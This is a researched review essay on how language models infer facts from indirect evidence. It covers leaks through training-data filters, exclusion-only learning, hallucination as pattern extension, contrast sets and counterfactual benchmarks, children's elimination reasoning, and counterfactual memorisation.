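*Connecting the Dots* warns that even if developers delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data, a model might still reconstruct it from the hints that remain. The researchers thought this unlikely for the models of 2024, because realistic cases would need much more complex reasoning than the paper's tasks.

It is difficult to test directly whether a model can assemble a fact from hints, because filters miss some of the documents that state it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats that flags documents containing suspicious terms, then uses a small classifier to review them. The researchers judge success by whether a model trained on the filtered data knows much less about the topic but about as much about everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98%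 of the targeted documents, although fewer than half of the documents it removed were targets. If the original data contained 100,000 targeted documents, 2,000 would remain, which may be enough for a model to learn the fact by reading it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that researchers could get basic French from an early language model whose training data seemed to contain none. Nobody can infer French vocabulary from English text alone, so the data probably did contain some French, for instance in quotations on English pages.

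*Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained on full data with models trained on data filtered to remove text about particular facts. The researchers looked for facts that the full models had learned and the filtered models had not, but found only 52 with one collection of training text and 261 with another, from Wikipedia. They suspect that the filters missed some relevant text. The test was multiple choice, so the filtered models could also have picked some correct answers by elimination or luck. They did better than the full models on some kinds of fact. A correct answer after filtering is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred the fact.

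Another way to withhold facts is to train a model only on old texts, since nobody in 1913 could have written about 1950. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treats a correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff as a sign that modern text has leaked into its training data. This is reasonable for events that no earlier text could have predicted, but earlier evidence may imply a scientific discovery. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports on talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on historical texts, and mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could derive general relativity. The article presents this as an open question. A success would be convincing only if researchers could rule out leaks.

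### Evidence made only of exclusions

No published experiment appears to have finetuned a language model on exclusions alone and then asked it for the one remaining answer. The image classifiers described earlier did learn from exclusions alone, but they could pool evidence across thousands of similar pictures.

In a related experiment based on the guessing game Taboo, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) finetuned 20 copies of Gemma 2, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, on conversations about a secret word. In each conversation, the assistant gave hints while the user guessed wrongly or asked for another hint, and the secret word never appeared. The wrong guesses ruled words out, but the hints also described the secret word. Since the words came from a list of 1,000 common nouns, ruling out one provides only about 0.001 bits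 of information, and a single good hint would provide far more.

Hu and colleagues also trained on negative facts, and some test answers depended on those facts. For example, if A and B share a birth year and A and C do not, then B and C do not either. In a harder version, some answers followed from negative facts alone. For instance, if A is not older than B, and B is not older than C, then A is not older than C. On all the yes-or-no questions in that version, the model scored 52.3%, compared with 86.5% when the prompt contained the facts. But each question concerned one relation between two people, and none required ruling out every candidate but one. In the parity task, each formula ruled out half of the possible assignments, but by stating a sum rather than denying a value.

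A direct test could keep the five code numbers and replace the distances with denials, such as "City 50337 is not Lagos". Four different denials for each code would leave one candidate, if the model knew the list of five cities. But as in the Halden Prize example, training on these denials with ordinary next-word prediction might make the wrong answers more likely.

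## Why can one learning process yield both correct inferences and hallucinations?

The hidden cities were real places, so researchers could check whether a model had inferred the right one from scattered hints. But a model can also fill in a missing fact by following a pattern that holds only in its training data. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that correct inferences and some hallucinations come from the same process, in which a model learns to associate facts that occur together, whether or not they are related.

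### Spoken languages and programming languages

Huang and colleagues invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the same language. One group, for example, lived in Paris and spoke French. The training text gave the city for all 100 people but the language for only four in each group. The researchers finetuned models on this text, then tested them on the languages of the other 80 people.

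They then repeated the experiment with arbitrary pairings. One version shuffled the languages so that, for example, people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The others paired a country of birth with a programming language, a profession with a disliked colour, and a sport with a type of music. The text might say that Daniel Gray was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly.

To score a model, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers for each person by the probability the model gave them. In the original version, the candidates were the five cities and the five languages. The mean rank is the average position of the answer that fits the pairing, counting first place as 0. Ranking all ten at random would give 4.5 on average. If the answer is a language, ranking the five languages above the cities but in random order would give 2 on average.

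| Model | City and language | City and shuffled language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

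With real pairings, the models almost always put the right language first. With arbitrary pairings, 17 of the 20 scores were better than 2 and ten were better than 1, so the models had usually learned something about the pairing from four people per group. But some scores, such as 1.84, are barely better than guessing among the five answers of the right kind, and Qwen failed on two of the tasks. The researchers also chose the learning rate that gave the best test score for each model and pairing, which makes all the results look somewhat better.

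Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with the names of 500 real people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. They paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and gave the sport for half of the people. Mean ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, while ranking the ten sports at random would give 4.5. Llama's mean rank of 2.29 had a standard error of 4.26, so it is very weak evidence of the effect.

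### Why real pairings are easier

Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn real pairings more easily because these match associations from pretraining. A model that already associates Paris with French could infer Raul's language after learning only that he lives in Paris. The four examples may do little more than teach it what kind of answer to give. For Brazil and Assembly, the examples are the only evidence of a connection.

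*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews related evidence that models may learn new knowledge more slowly in finetuning than examples that agree with what they already know. Existing knowledge could also interfere, since four of the five models did worse on shuffled languages than on programming languages, though Gemma did equally well on both. But Gemma and OLMo did worst on professions and colours, where they probably had no strong existing association to overcome, so conflict with pretraining can't explain all the differences.

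### One matrix or two

To explain how so few examples can be enough, Huang and colleagues analysed a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has one attention layer and no pretraining. It takes a name and a relation, such as "Raul" and "speaks", and scores every possible answer.

In the simplest version of the analysis, a matrix W has a row for each answer and a column for each name and each relation. An answer's score is the sum of two entries in its row, one for the name and one for the relation. The entries for "speaks" can favour languages over cities, but they are the same for every name, so the entries for "Raul" have to determine which language scores highest.

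Transformers normally compute W as the product of two matrices. The value matrix converts each name into a list of hidden features, and the output matrix converts those features into scores. Theorists often merge the two into a single matrix to simplify the mathematics, and both versions can produce exactly the same scores.

The two versions nevertheless learn differently. Huang and colleagues trained them on 80 names in 20 groups of four, giving both facts for one person per group and only the first fact for the other three. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices filled in the missing answers. They also prove that if all the merged version's answers start out equal, it always gives the possible second facts equal probability for the people in the test, so with 20 to choose from, the right answer never gets more than 5%.

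### How a small nuclear norm fills the gap

Many matrices fit the training data, and gradient descent tends towards some more than others. Huang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, long training pushes W towards the smallest matrix that scores every right answer in the training data at least one point above every wrong one. But "smallest" means something different in each of the two versions.

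Size means the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) for the merged matrix, and the nuclear norm for the separate matrices. To calculate the nuclear norm, we break a matrix into layers, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The columns are at right angles to one another, and so are the rows. The size of each layer is a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of these values. A matrix that repeats one pattern needs only one layer, so it tends to have a small nuclear norm.

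Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training text says that Alice speaks French but doesn't give Raul's language. In this simplified matrix, a positive entry means that the name favours Paris over other cities, or French over other languages:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

Training fixes three entries and leaves x free. The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²). The nuclear norm of a 2×2 matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant, so here it is √(3 + x² + 2\|x − 1\|).

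| Value of x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when x is 0, which leaves Raul's language blank. The nuclear norm is smallest when x is 1, which gives him the same preference for French as Alice. Setting x to 1 makes the two rows identical, so the matrix has only one layer, and removing the second layer lowers the nuclear norm by more than the larger entry raises it.

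When W is the product of two separate matrices, gradient descent tends to keep both small, and the smallest pair that produces a given W has a total size set by W's nuclear norm. Sharing hidden features can reduce this size. If Alice and Raul share a feature for living in Paris, the output matrix can connect that feature to both "Paris" and "French". What the model learns about Alice's language then also applies to Raul. In one run with 80 names and 20 groups, four hidden features were enough, far fewer than one per group.

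When fewer people have a known language than an unknown one, the missing entries become √(known/unknown). In the large-model experiments, each group had four people with a known second fact and 16 without, which would give √(4/16), or 0.5. If only one person in 101 had a known language, the value would still be 0.1. Any positive value puts French ahead of the other languages, and because training keeps enlarging the whole matrix, even a small lead can eventually become near-certainty. This helps explain why a few examples can be enough.

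The calculation would be the same if we replaced Paris with Brazil and French with Assembly. It therefore explains why the models can learn both real and made-up pairings, but not why they do better on real ones, which presumably depends on pretraining. The theory also describes only a one-layer model, and for separate matrices the proof covers only fixed attention. The larger models may have filled in the missing answers in the same way, but the theory doesn't show that they did.

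### Shared features in larger models

Later research supports the idea that shared features let a model transfer facts from one person or thing to another. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) study nearly the same task in another simplified transformer. They prove that training on all the facts together can make the model's internal vectors for two people with a common property nearly parallel. A second property that the model learns for one person then transfers to the other.

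They also found that the order of training matters. If the model first learns that Alice and Raul live in Paris, and later that Alice speaks French, it infers that Raul speaks French. If it first learns that Raul lives in Paris and Alice speaks French, and only later that Alice lives in Paris, it can fit all three facts without making the inference. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory.

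*Feature Resemblance* treats this as analogical reasoning and scores whether a property transfers, not whether the result is true. In one example, the model learns that pikas and finches have feathers and that a pika is a bird, and should infer that a finch is a bird. The conclusion is true, but both premises about pikas are false, since pikas are mammals and have no feathers.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) applies the analysis of separate output and value matrices to facts that models can't recall in reverse. It proves that adding "identity bridges" to the training data can help a one-layer transformer recall such facts in reverse. Xu and colleagues describe an identity bridge as an example that links an item to itself. They show that two-step inference can work as a form of analogy when the training data includes these bridges.

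In Huang and colleagues' main experiments, the information that grouped people came from finetuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, instead used groups that models already knew from pretraining. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, and finetuned models on the animals for some places without mentioning continents. They then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris also answered "crab" for Munich. The prompts presented the animals as emblems in a novel, so the models weren't learning false claims about real places.

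They did this for 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before finetuning, they measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as a place's continent, from the model's activations for each name. Within each model, relations whose answers the probe read more accurately also generalised better, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could state the original answers, how common the names were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

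A model's ability to recall a fact was therefore not enough for it to draw new inferences from that fact. The models' errors also suggest this. When a model wrongly gave Munich the zebra, Asia's animal, the probe's top answers for Munich included Asia more often than the original model's own top answers did. These are correlations, since Mehri and Schütze didn't test the effect of changing how readable a relation was, but they fit the theory that new labels spread through shared features.

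### Is following an arbitrary pattern a hallucination?

Huang and colleagues call an inference from one fact to another generalisation if the facts are causally related and hallucination if they aren't. By this criterion, a model generalises when it infers that someone living in Paris speaks French, and hallucinates when it infers that someone born in Brazil codes in Assembly. The criterion is useful because a causal link is a reason to expect a pattern to hold outside the training data. Without one, a pattern in a few documents is a poor basis for claims about other people.

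But the arbitrary rule has no exceptions in the training data. If 20 people had each picked one of five programming languages at random, the chance that everyone from the same country would pick the same language, with a different language for each country, is about 1 in 800 billion. Something about how the data arose must link country and language, so we can reasonably expect the other 80 people to follow the same rule. They do, because the researchers assigned their languages in the same way. The models in the "hallucination" columns therefore get their best scores by correctly predicting the missing data.

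Mehri and Schütze count the same kind of behaviour as generalisation, although their animal labels are just as arbitrary. They argue that researchers often assume a model shouldn't generate any claim its pretraining text didn't state or imply, and that this assumption "may be misguided". If a text says that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, a model should infer that French is probably her native language, even though this inference could be wrong.

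Whether the inference is sound depends partly on whom it is about. Suppose the 100 people all worked for a company whose Brazilian office used only Assembly. It would then be sensible to infer that another employee born in Brazil codes in Assembly. But the reason would be the office rather than the country of birth, so it would not be sensible to infer the same about Brazilians in general. The main experiments tested only people whose first fact was in the training data, so they don't show whether the models would make the broader claim.

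The causal criterion also fits some cases badly. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, although it doesn't cause the storm. Cities and languages are causally related, yet Huang and colleagues classify the shuffled languages as hallucination. Inferring Mandarin for someone in Paris is a problem because the model's background knowledge favours French, even though four examples favour Mandarin. For Brazil and Assembly, background knowledge gives little reason to expect any particular language. If hallucination means making a claim without adequate support, the label is easier to justify when a model ignores contrary evidence than when it extends the only pattern it has.

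Mean rank also doesn't show whether a model would make the claim. Assembly could rank first among ten candidates with a probability of only 3%, and the model might still answer an open question with "I don't know." *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides more direct evidence about confidence. Its experiments varied how strongly certain family names correlated with personal attributes in the training data. With stronger correlations, models gave more false answers with high confidence. Training models to refuse questions they couldn't answer didn't prevent these false answers, and probes of the models' internal activations didn't detect them. This would make sense if the models produced false answers in much the same way as true ones.

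Some other hallucinations after finetuning come from a model losing access to knowledge it already had, rather than extending a pattern to new cases. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), for example, accuracy on known facts held out of finetuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data didn't include the new facts.

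In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the training data contained only positive examples that fitted the rule. As in Gold's theorem, such examples can't show that a learner has overgeneralised. The text could correct the rule by describing a Brazilian-born person who codes only in Python, or by saying that Raul was born in Brazil and doesn't code in Assembly. The second correction would help only if the model learned what "doesn't" meant.

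## What must a test hold out to show inference?

Huang and colleagues' models could score well on the missing facts just by extending the pattern in their training data. What a high score shows depends on the split, meaning which examples a model trains on and which the researchers hold out for the test.

### What each kind of split excludes

Researchers can hold out particular examples, wordings, combinations of familiar parts, or whole types of question. Each choice rules out only some of the ways a model could reach the right answer.

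| What is new in the test | What the split excludes | What can still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Recall of the exact test items | Accidental patterns shared by training and test items |
| Wordings | Recall tied to particular phrases | Recall of the same fact in other words |
| Combinations of known parts | Recall of a whole arrangement | A habit that works without combining the parts |
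| Question types | Practice on that form of question | Related practice that slipped into the training data |

Most benchmarks split one collection of examples at random into training and test sets, so an accidental pattern appears in both. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows. A model that sees "cat" can therefore rule out that answer without comparing the sentences.

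Rewording a test question rules out memorisation of the exact string, but not memorisation of the fact. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) reword "Is it true that cats are mammals?" as a question about whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate. A model that has memorised that cats are mammals can answer both.

Adding edits that change the meaning makes the test stricter. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solved maths problems with no written reasoning to work from. They might have worked out the answers internally or memorised them, so the paper tests them with both rewordings and small edits that alter the problem. After such an edit, a model that recalls the old answer should keep giving it, while a model that reasons should change it.

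A model can also use shortcuts on new combinations. DROP, a reading comprehension test, often asks which of two events in a passage happened first. The pair of events can be new to the model, but as Gardner and colleagues point out, the order of events in these questions typically follows their order in the passage, so a model can often answer without comparing any dates.

New question types are usually the strictest of the four, provided they really are new. In its function task, *Connecting the Dots* finetuned models on two of the question types it tested, adding and composing functions, so good scores on those could come partly from practice. A model can still guess a likely answer to a new type of question, so researchers also need the comparison across code names described earlier.

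### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical test items with different right answers. Gardner and colleagues made them for ten existing tests. Experts, usually the people who had created the original test, edited items by hand without looking at a model's answers. For instance, they changed a review's complaint that a film failed to connect with its audience into praise for connecting deeply. In DROP, they swapped the dates of events, changed "shortest" to "longest" and added steps to the calculations.

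An edit like this leaves most of the text unchanged. A shortcut that relies on the unchanged text gives the same answer before and after the edit, and at least one of the two answers is wrong. The table shows how models at or near the best of their time did on four of the tests. The last column counts a set only if the model got every item right, including the original.

| Test | Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets correct (%) |
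|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions about numbers and events | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows a shortcut that the original test largely missed. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Random guessing between the two words would get both sentences in such a pair right 25% of the time, but the model did so only 17.3% of the time. It tended to pick the same word whatever followed "with".

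To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered items they had not written from four of the tests. Their accuracy on film reviews fell by 0.4 points, compared with 9.6 for the model. On Quoref, a test of working out whom a passage refers to, they lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so greater difficulty could explain some of the model's drop.

Giving credit for a set only when every item in it is right exposes a model that ignores the edits. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) notes that a model getting one item in each pair right scores 50% on accuracy but zero on pairs. However, the stricter score also falls as sets get larger. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five items in a set right only 59% of the time.

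Current models are much stronger than those of 2020, and some contrast sets no longer challenge the best ones. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* tests whether a model can tell misogynistic uses of Hindi-English slurs from texts that only mention or condemn them. A frontier language model classified all 416 items correctly. The researchers don't conclude that such models have solved the problem, because high scores were easy to get on their data. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model follows a wrong rule but can't confirm that it follows the right one, because nobody can write every possible edit.

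### Altered problems

Gu and Chen tested whether more recent models give consistent answers to logic questions. They wrote 350 questions and four altered versions of each. In one question, the model is told that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and it must answer whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Another version adds two negations to the question, which leaves the answer unchanged, and another adds a single negation, which reverses the answer.

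The table shows results from April 2026. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the model answered both the original and altered questions correctly. "High" means the researchers set the model to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Original question | All five versions | Contrapositive | Double negation | Single negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 |
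| GPT-5.4-mini (high) | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 |

On yes-or-no questions like these, models have mostly stopped ignoring a single "not". Models that answered immediately still struggled with stacked negations. In the stacked-negation category, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 50% of questions without long reasoning and 94% with it.

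But on questions about "all" and "some", long reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score for complete sets from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution. They checked the key by hand but didn't measure whether independent annotators agreed with it, so the key itself could be wrong in some of these cases.

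Other researchers change a problem's content but keep its logic. GSM-Symbolic, a test of school maths, replaces entities in fixed problem templates, according to *MemoReason* (2026). This prevents a model from reusing a remembered answer, though it can still reuse a remembered solution template. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) cites evidence that strong models recited templates for elementary problems and did significantly worse after minor changes. *MemoReason* pairs questions about real facts with fictitious versions that have the same structure. If a model does better on the real version, the extra accuracy probably comes from what it remembers about the world.

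Multiple-choice tests allow a similar check. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a language model minimally rewrites each question so that a different option becomes correct, while the options and their order stay the same. A model that has memorised the correct letter will then get the new question wrong. However, the rewriting model may make mistakes. Gardner and colleagues preferred human experts because a program that reliably changes the right answer usually must already be able to do the task.

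### Counterfactual rules

A more drastic test changes the rules themselves. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 36 is 61, but in base 9, where each column carries at nine, it is 62. A model that understands carrying can adapt, while one that has memorised sums will tend to answer 61.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), as summarised in *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), used tests of this kind to compare how GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 performed on 11 tasks under normal and altered conditions. The models showed some ability to solve the altered tasks but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well. Models that did better under normal conditions usually did better under altered ones too, so the researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. A lower score under unfamiliar rules doesn't prove that a model recited its original answers, because people who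 understand addition also make more mistakes in base 9.

Fixed tests can leak into later training data. *MatheMagic* (2025) therefore generates new questions from nine changes to the rules of arithmetic. The study used five sets of 405 questions, and researchers can generate more whenever models may have seen the old ones.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates calculating the effect of a change from inferring a hidden fact. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input. If a question gives the secret number as 7 and changes the input to 5, the model only has to calculate 12. In a true counterfactual question, the model learns that an input of 3 produced 10 and must say what an input of 5 would have produced, so it first has to infer that the secret number is 7. On coding problems, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on the first kind of question but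 scored below half on the second.

Newer models also have difficulty with open-ended counterfactuals. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), six models traced the long-term consequences of a changed premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. These scores depend partly on how many consequences an answer covers, so they aren't percentages of correct inferences. Questions with one determinate answer therefore give more direct evidence about elimination.

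### The four-cup task

Developmental psychologists have had to distinguish reasoning by elimination from simpler strategies in young children. In the usual test, an experimenter hides a toy in one of two containers and shows the child that one is empty. *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) reports that 23-month-olds chose the correct container on 78.5% of trials.

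That success has at least three explanations. The toddler may reason that the toy is in A or B and isn't in A, so it must be in B, which is called a disjunctive syllogism. But the toddler would also choose B if they thought of each bucket separately as a place where the toy might be, or if they just avoided empty buckets.

Mody and Carey separated these explanations with four cups in two pairs. The experimenter hid one sticker in each pair, behind a screen, so the child couldn't see which cup held it. A second experimenter then picked a cup and found it empty. Its partner therefore had to hold a sticker, while each cup in the other pair had a 50% chance. A child who only avoids the empty cup should choose its partner a third of the time, but a child who infers where the sticker is should choose it more often.

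The 96 children also did training trials with three cups, in which one sticker went into a cup on its own. In these trials, they had to make the same choice between one certain cup and two uncertain ones, but didn't have to eliminate any. The table shows how often children chose correctly, along with results from a later study, *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction?* (Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw, 2020).

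| Age | Mody and Carey: no elimination needed (%) | Mody and Carey: one cup empty (%) | Gautam and colleagues: one cup empty (%) | Gautam and colleagues: one sticker removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 47 | 36 | 72 | 54 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 76 | 60 |
| 4 | 71 | 64 | 80 | 74 |
| 5 | 72 | 76 | 82 | 98 |
| Random choice of cup | 33 | 33 | 33 | 67 |

In Mody and Carey's study, children aged 2.5 almost never chose the empty cup but picked evenly among the other three. They had done better than chance in training, so they could follow two hidings and preferred a cup that was sure to hold a sticker. Their difficulty therefore involved elimination or keeping track of four cups. From age three, children chose the cup paired with the empty one more often than chance.

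Gautam and colleagues suspected that the procedure drew attention to the correct pair, because a child might look wherever the experimenter had just revealed a cup. They added trials in which a puppet found a sticker and took it away. The other cup in that pair was then certainly empty, so the child should switch to the other pair. Only the five-year-olds did this reliably. But the younger children didn't always stay with the same pair either, so the suspected shortcut doesn't explain their results. The researchers suggest that these children may have understood "A or B" as allowing a sticker in both cups.

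Brian Leahy and Susan Carey later proposed that young children make one guess about each sticker and treat it as fact. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* calls this the minimal model of possibility. Such a child might guess that the stickers are in A and C. After seeing that A is empty, the child would move the first guess to B, regard B and C as equally certain, and choose B half the time. The relevant chance level would then be 50%, not 33%. Mody and Carey's 58% for three-year-olds is not clearly above 50%, although every age group in the later study scored clearly above it.

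In other studies, younger children succeeded when the task changed. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, for example, children aged 2.5 succeeded when the experimenter gave the information through spoken negation.

*Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) shows why a test needs trials that reverse the correct response. Jones and Call let great apes search for two pieces of food, usually one in each pair of cups. One orangutan switched pairs after 90% of successful first searches but only 8% of unsuccessful ones, as if she were reasoning. They then put both pieces in the same pair on some trials, so that an ape who found one should stay with that pair. She now made some errors typical of a fixed rule to switch after a success. Jones and Call note that the mixture of trials may also have overloaded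 the apes, who could then have been choosing at random.

### A test for exclusion-only training

The same approach could test whether a language model can learn a fact from exclusions alone. Suppose researchers invent code names such as "Place 41827" and assign each one to a city from a list of ten: Paris, Tokyo, Lagos, Oslo, Cairo, Toronto, Lima, Nairobi, Sydney and São Paulo. Every training document begins with an instruction that lists the cities and explains that each code stands for one of them, chosen at random. The documents never state which one.

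For some codes, the documents rule out nine cities, leaving one. For others, they rule out six, leaving four. The codes with six exclusions are like the uncertain pair of cups, because the evidence narrows the answer without settling it.

If the documents only ruled cities out, the right answer would be the one city that never appeared with its code, and a model could pick it without understanding "not". The researchers should therefore mention the cities that are not ruled out just as often, in neutral sentences such as "Nobody has checked whether Place 41827 is Paris." If each city appears in 100 documents per code, every code has 1,000 documents, whether they rule out nine cities or six. Each city should also be the right answer equally often, so that a model that always says "Paris" scores 10%.

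The neutral sentences may create their own shortcut, since a model could learn to choose the city described as unchecked. A few control codes can expose this shortcut. For these codes, the documents rule out six cities, describe one as unchecked and never mention the other three. A model that reasons correctly would consider the four remaining cities equally likely, while a model using the shortcut would choose the unchecked one.

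The questions should cover facts that follow from a city's identity, as well as its name. All ten cities use different currencies, so a model that has identified Place 41827 as Paris should say that shops there take euros, even though no training document mentions money. Some of these facts are certain even when several cities remain possible. If the four remaining cities are Lima, Nairobi, Sydney and São Paulo, the place must be south of the equator. If they are Paris, Tokyo, Lima and Sydney, the chance that it is south of the equator is 50%.

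Different strategies predict different probabilities:

| Strategy | Nine exclusions | Six exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound elimination | 100% on the remaining city | 25% on each remaining city |
| Ignoring the exclusions | 10% on every city | 10% on every city |
| Eliminating, then treating a guess as fact | 100% on the remaining city | Nearly 100% on one of the four |
| Repeating names from the denials | Mostly on excluded cities | Mostly on excluded cities |
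| Always declining to answer | No answer | No answer |

Sound elimination and hallucination both give the right city for codes with nine exclusions, so we can't use those codes to tell them apart. Accuracy doesn't separate them on codes with six exclusions either. If the researchers secretly assign each of these codes one of its four remaining cities at random, a model that commits to one of the four will be right 25% of the time, and so will a sound reasoner forced to choose.

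The probabilities do distinguish them. With the usual loss measured in bits, a model that gives each of the four cities 25% has a loss of 2 bits per question. A model that gives one city 97% and each of the other three 1% has an average loss of about 5 bits. That is worse than the 3.3 bits for a model that learned nothing and spreads probability evenly over all ten cities. Researchers need to examine each code separately, because a model that strongly favors a different city for each code could still average 25% per city.

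*CausalT5k* (2026) applies a similar principle to causal questions. Its hardest questions include some that the evidence can't settle, and it counts a forced yes or no on these as a failure. Including both kinds of code also catches the opposite failure, which is too much caution. A model as cautious as GPT-5.4 was about "all" and "some" could do well with six exclusions by saying that it can't tell, but the same answer would be wrong with nine.

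Researchers could also adapt the choice between cups by naming two codes and asking the model which one the evidence identifies. A model that had guessed once about each code and treated both guesses as facts would have no basis for choosing the code with nine exclusions over the other.

Twin models help separate the effect of the evidence from the model's prior. The researchers finetune two copies of the same model. The first copy's documents state that Place 41827 is not Tokyo and that nobody has checked Paris. The second copy's documents are identical except that the two city names are swapped. Any general preference for Paris, or accidental association with the number 41827, starts out the same in both copies.

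Suppose the first copy gives Paris 40% and Tokyo 10%, while the second gives Paris 30% and Tokyo 15%. Both would answer "Paris", so one is right and the other wrong. But Paris is four times as likely as Tokyo in the first copy and only twice as likely in the second, so the evidence moved the model in the right direction without overcoming its prior. If that ratio were higher in the second copy, training on the denials would have made the denied claims more likely. Repeating the experiment with new codes and assignments would show whether the difference was consistent or due to chance in training.

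A separate copy of the model should train on the matching affirmative statements, such as "Place 41827 is Paris", so that the exclusion-only models never see a positive example.

The same test could teach the exclusions by penalizing answers such as "Place 41827 is Lagos". A correct name would then be weak evidence of inference, because making nine of ten possible answers less likely can directly make the tenth more likely. The question about currency would be more informative, since no answer about money would have been penalized.

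## Can an answer be traced to training data or to computation inside the model?

The tests described so far judge a model by its answers alone. If a model says that shops in Place 41827 take euros, researchers can also change the training data and see whether the answer changes, or examine the numbers the model computes while producing it.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how much a document, x, improves a model's predictions of that same document:

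mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Suppose models trained with a certain news report predict 70% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 42%. The report's score is the difference, 0.28. A page of boilerplate might score only 0.03 (95% minus 92%), because models trained without that page can learn the template from other copies.

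Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so one pair gives a noisy estimate. Training many pairs for every document would take too much compute. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. In a collection of news articles, a text in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and automated notices about stock options scored about 0.04. Among documents with near duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores.

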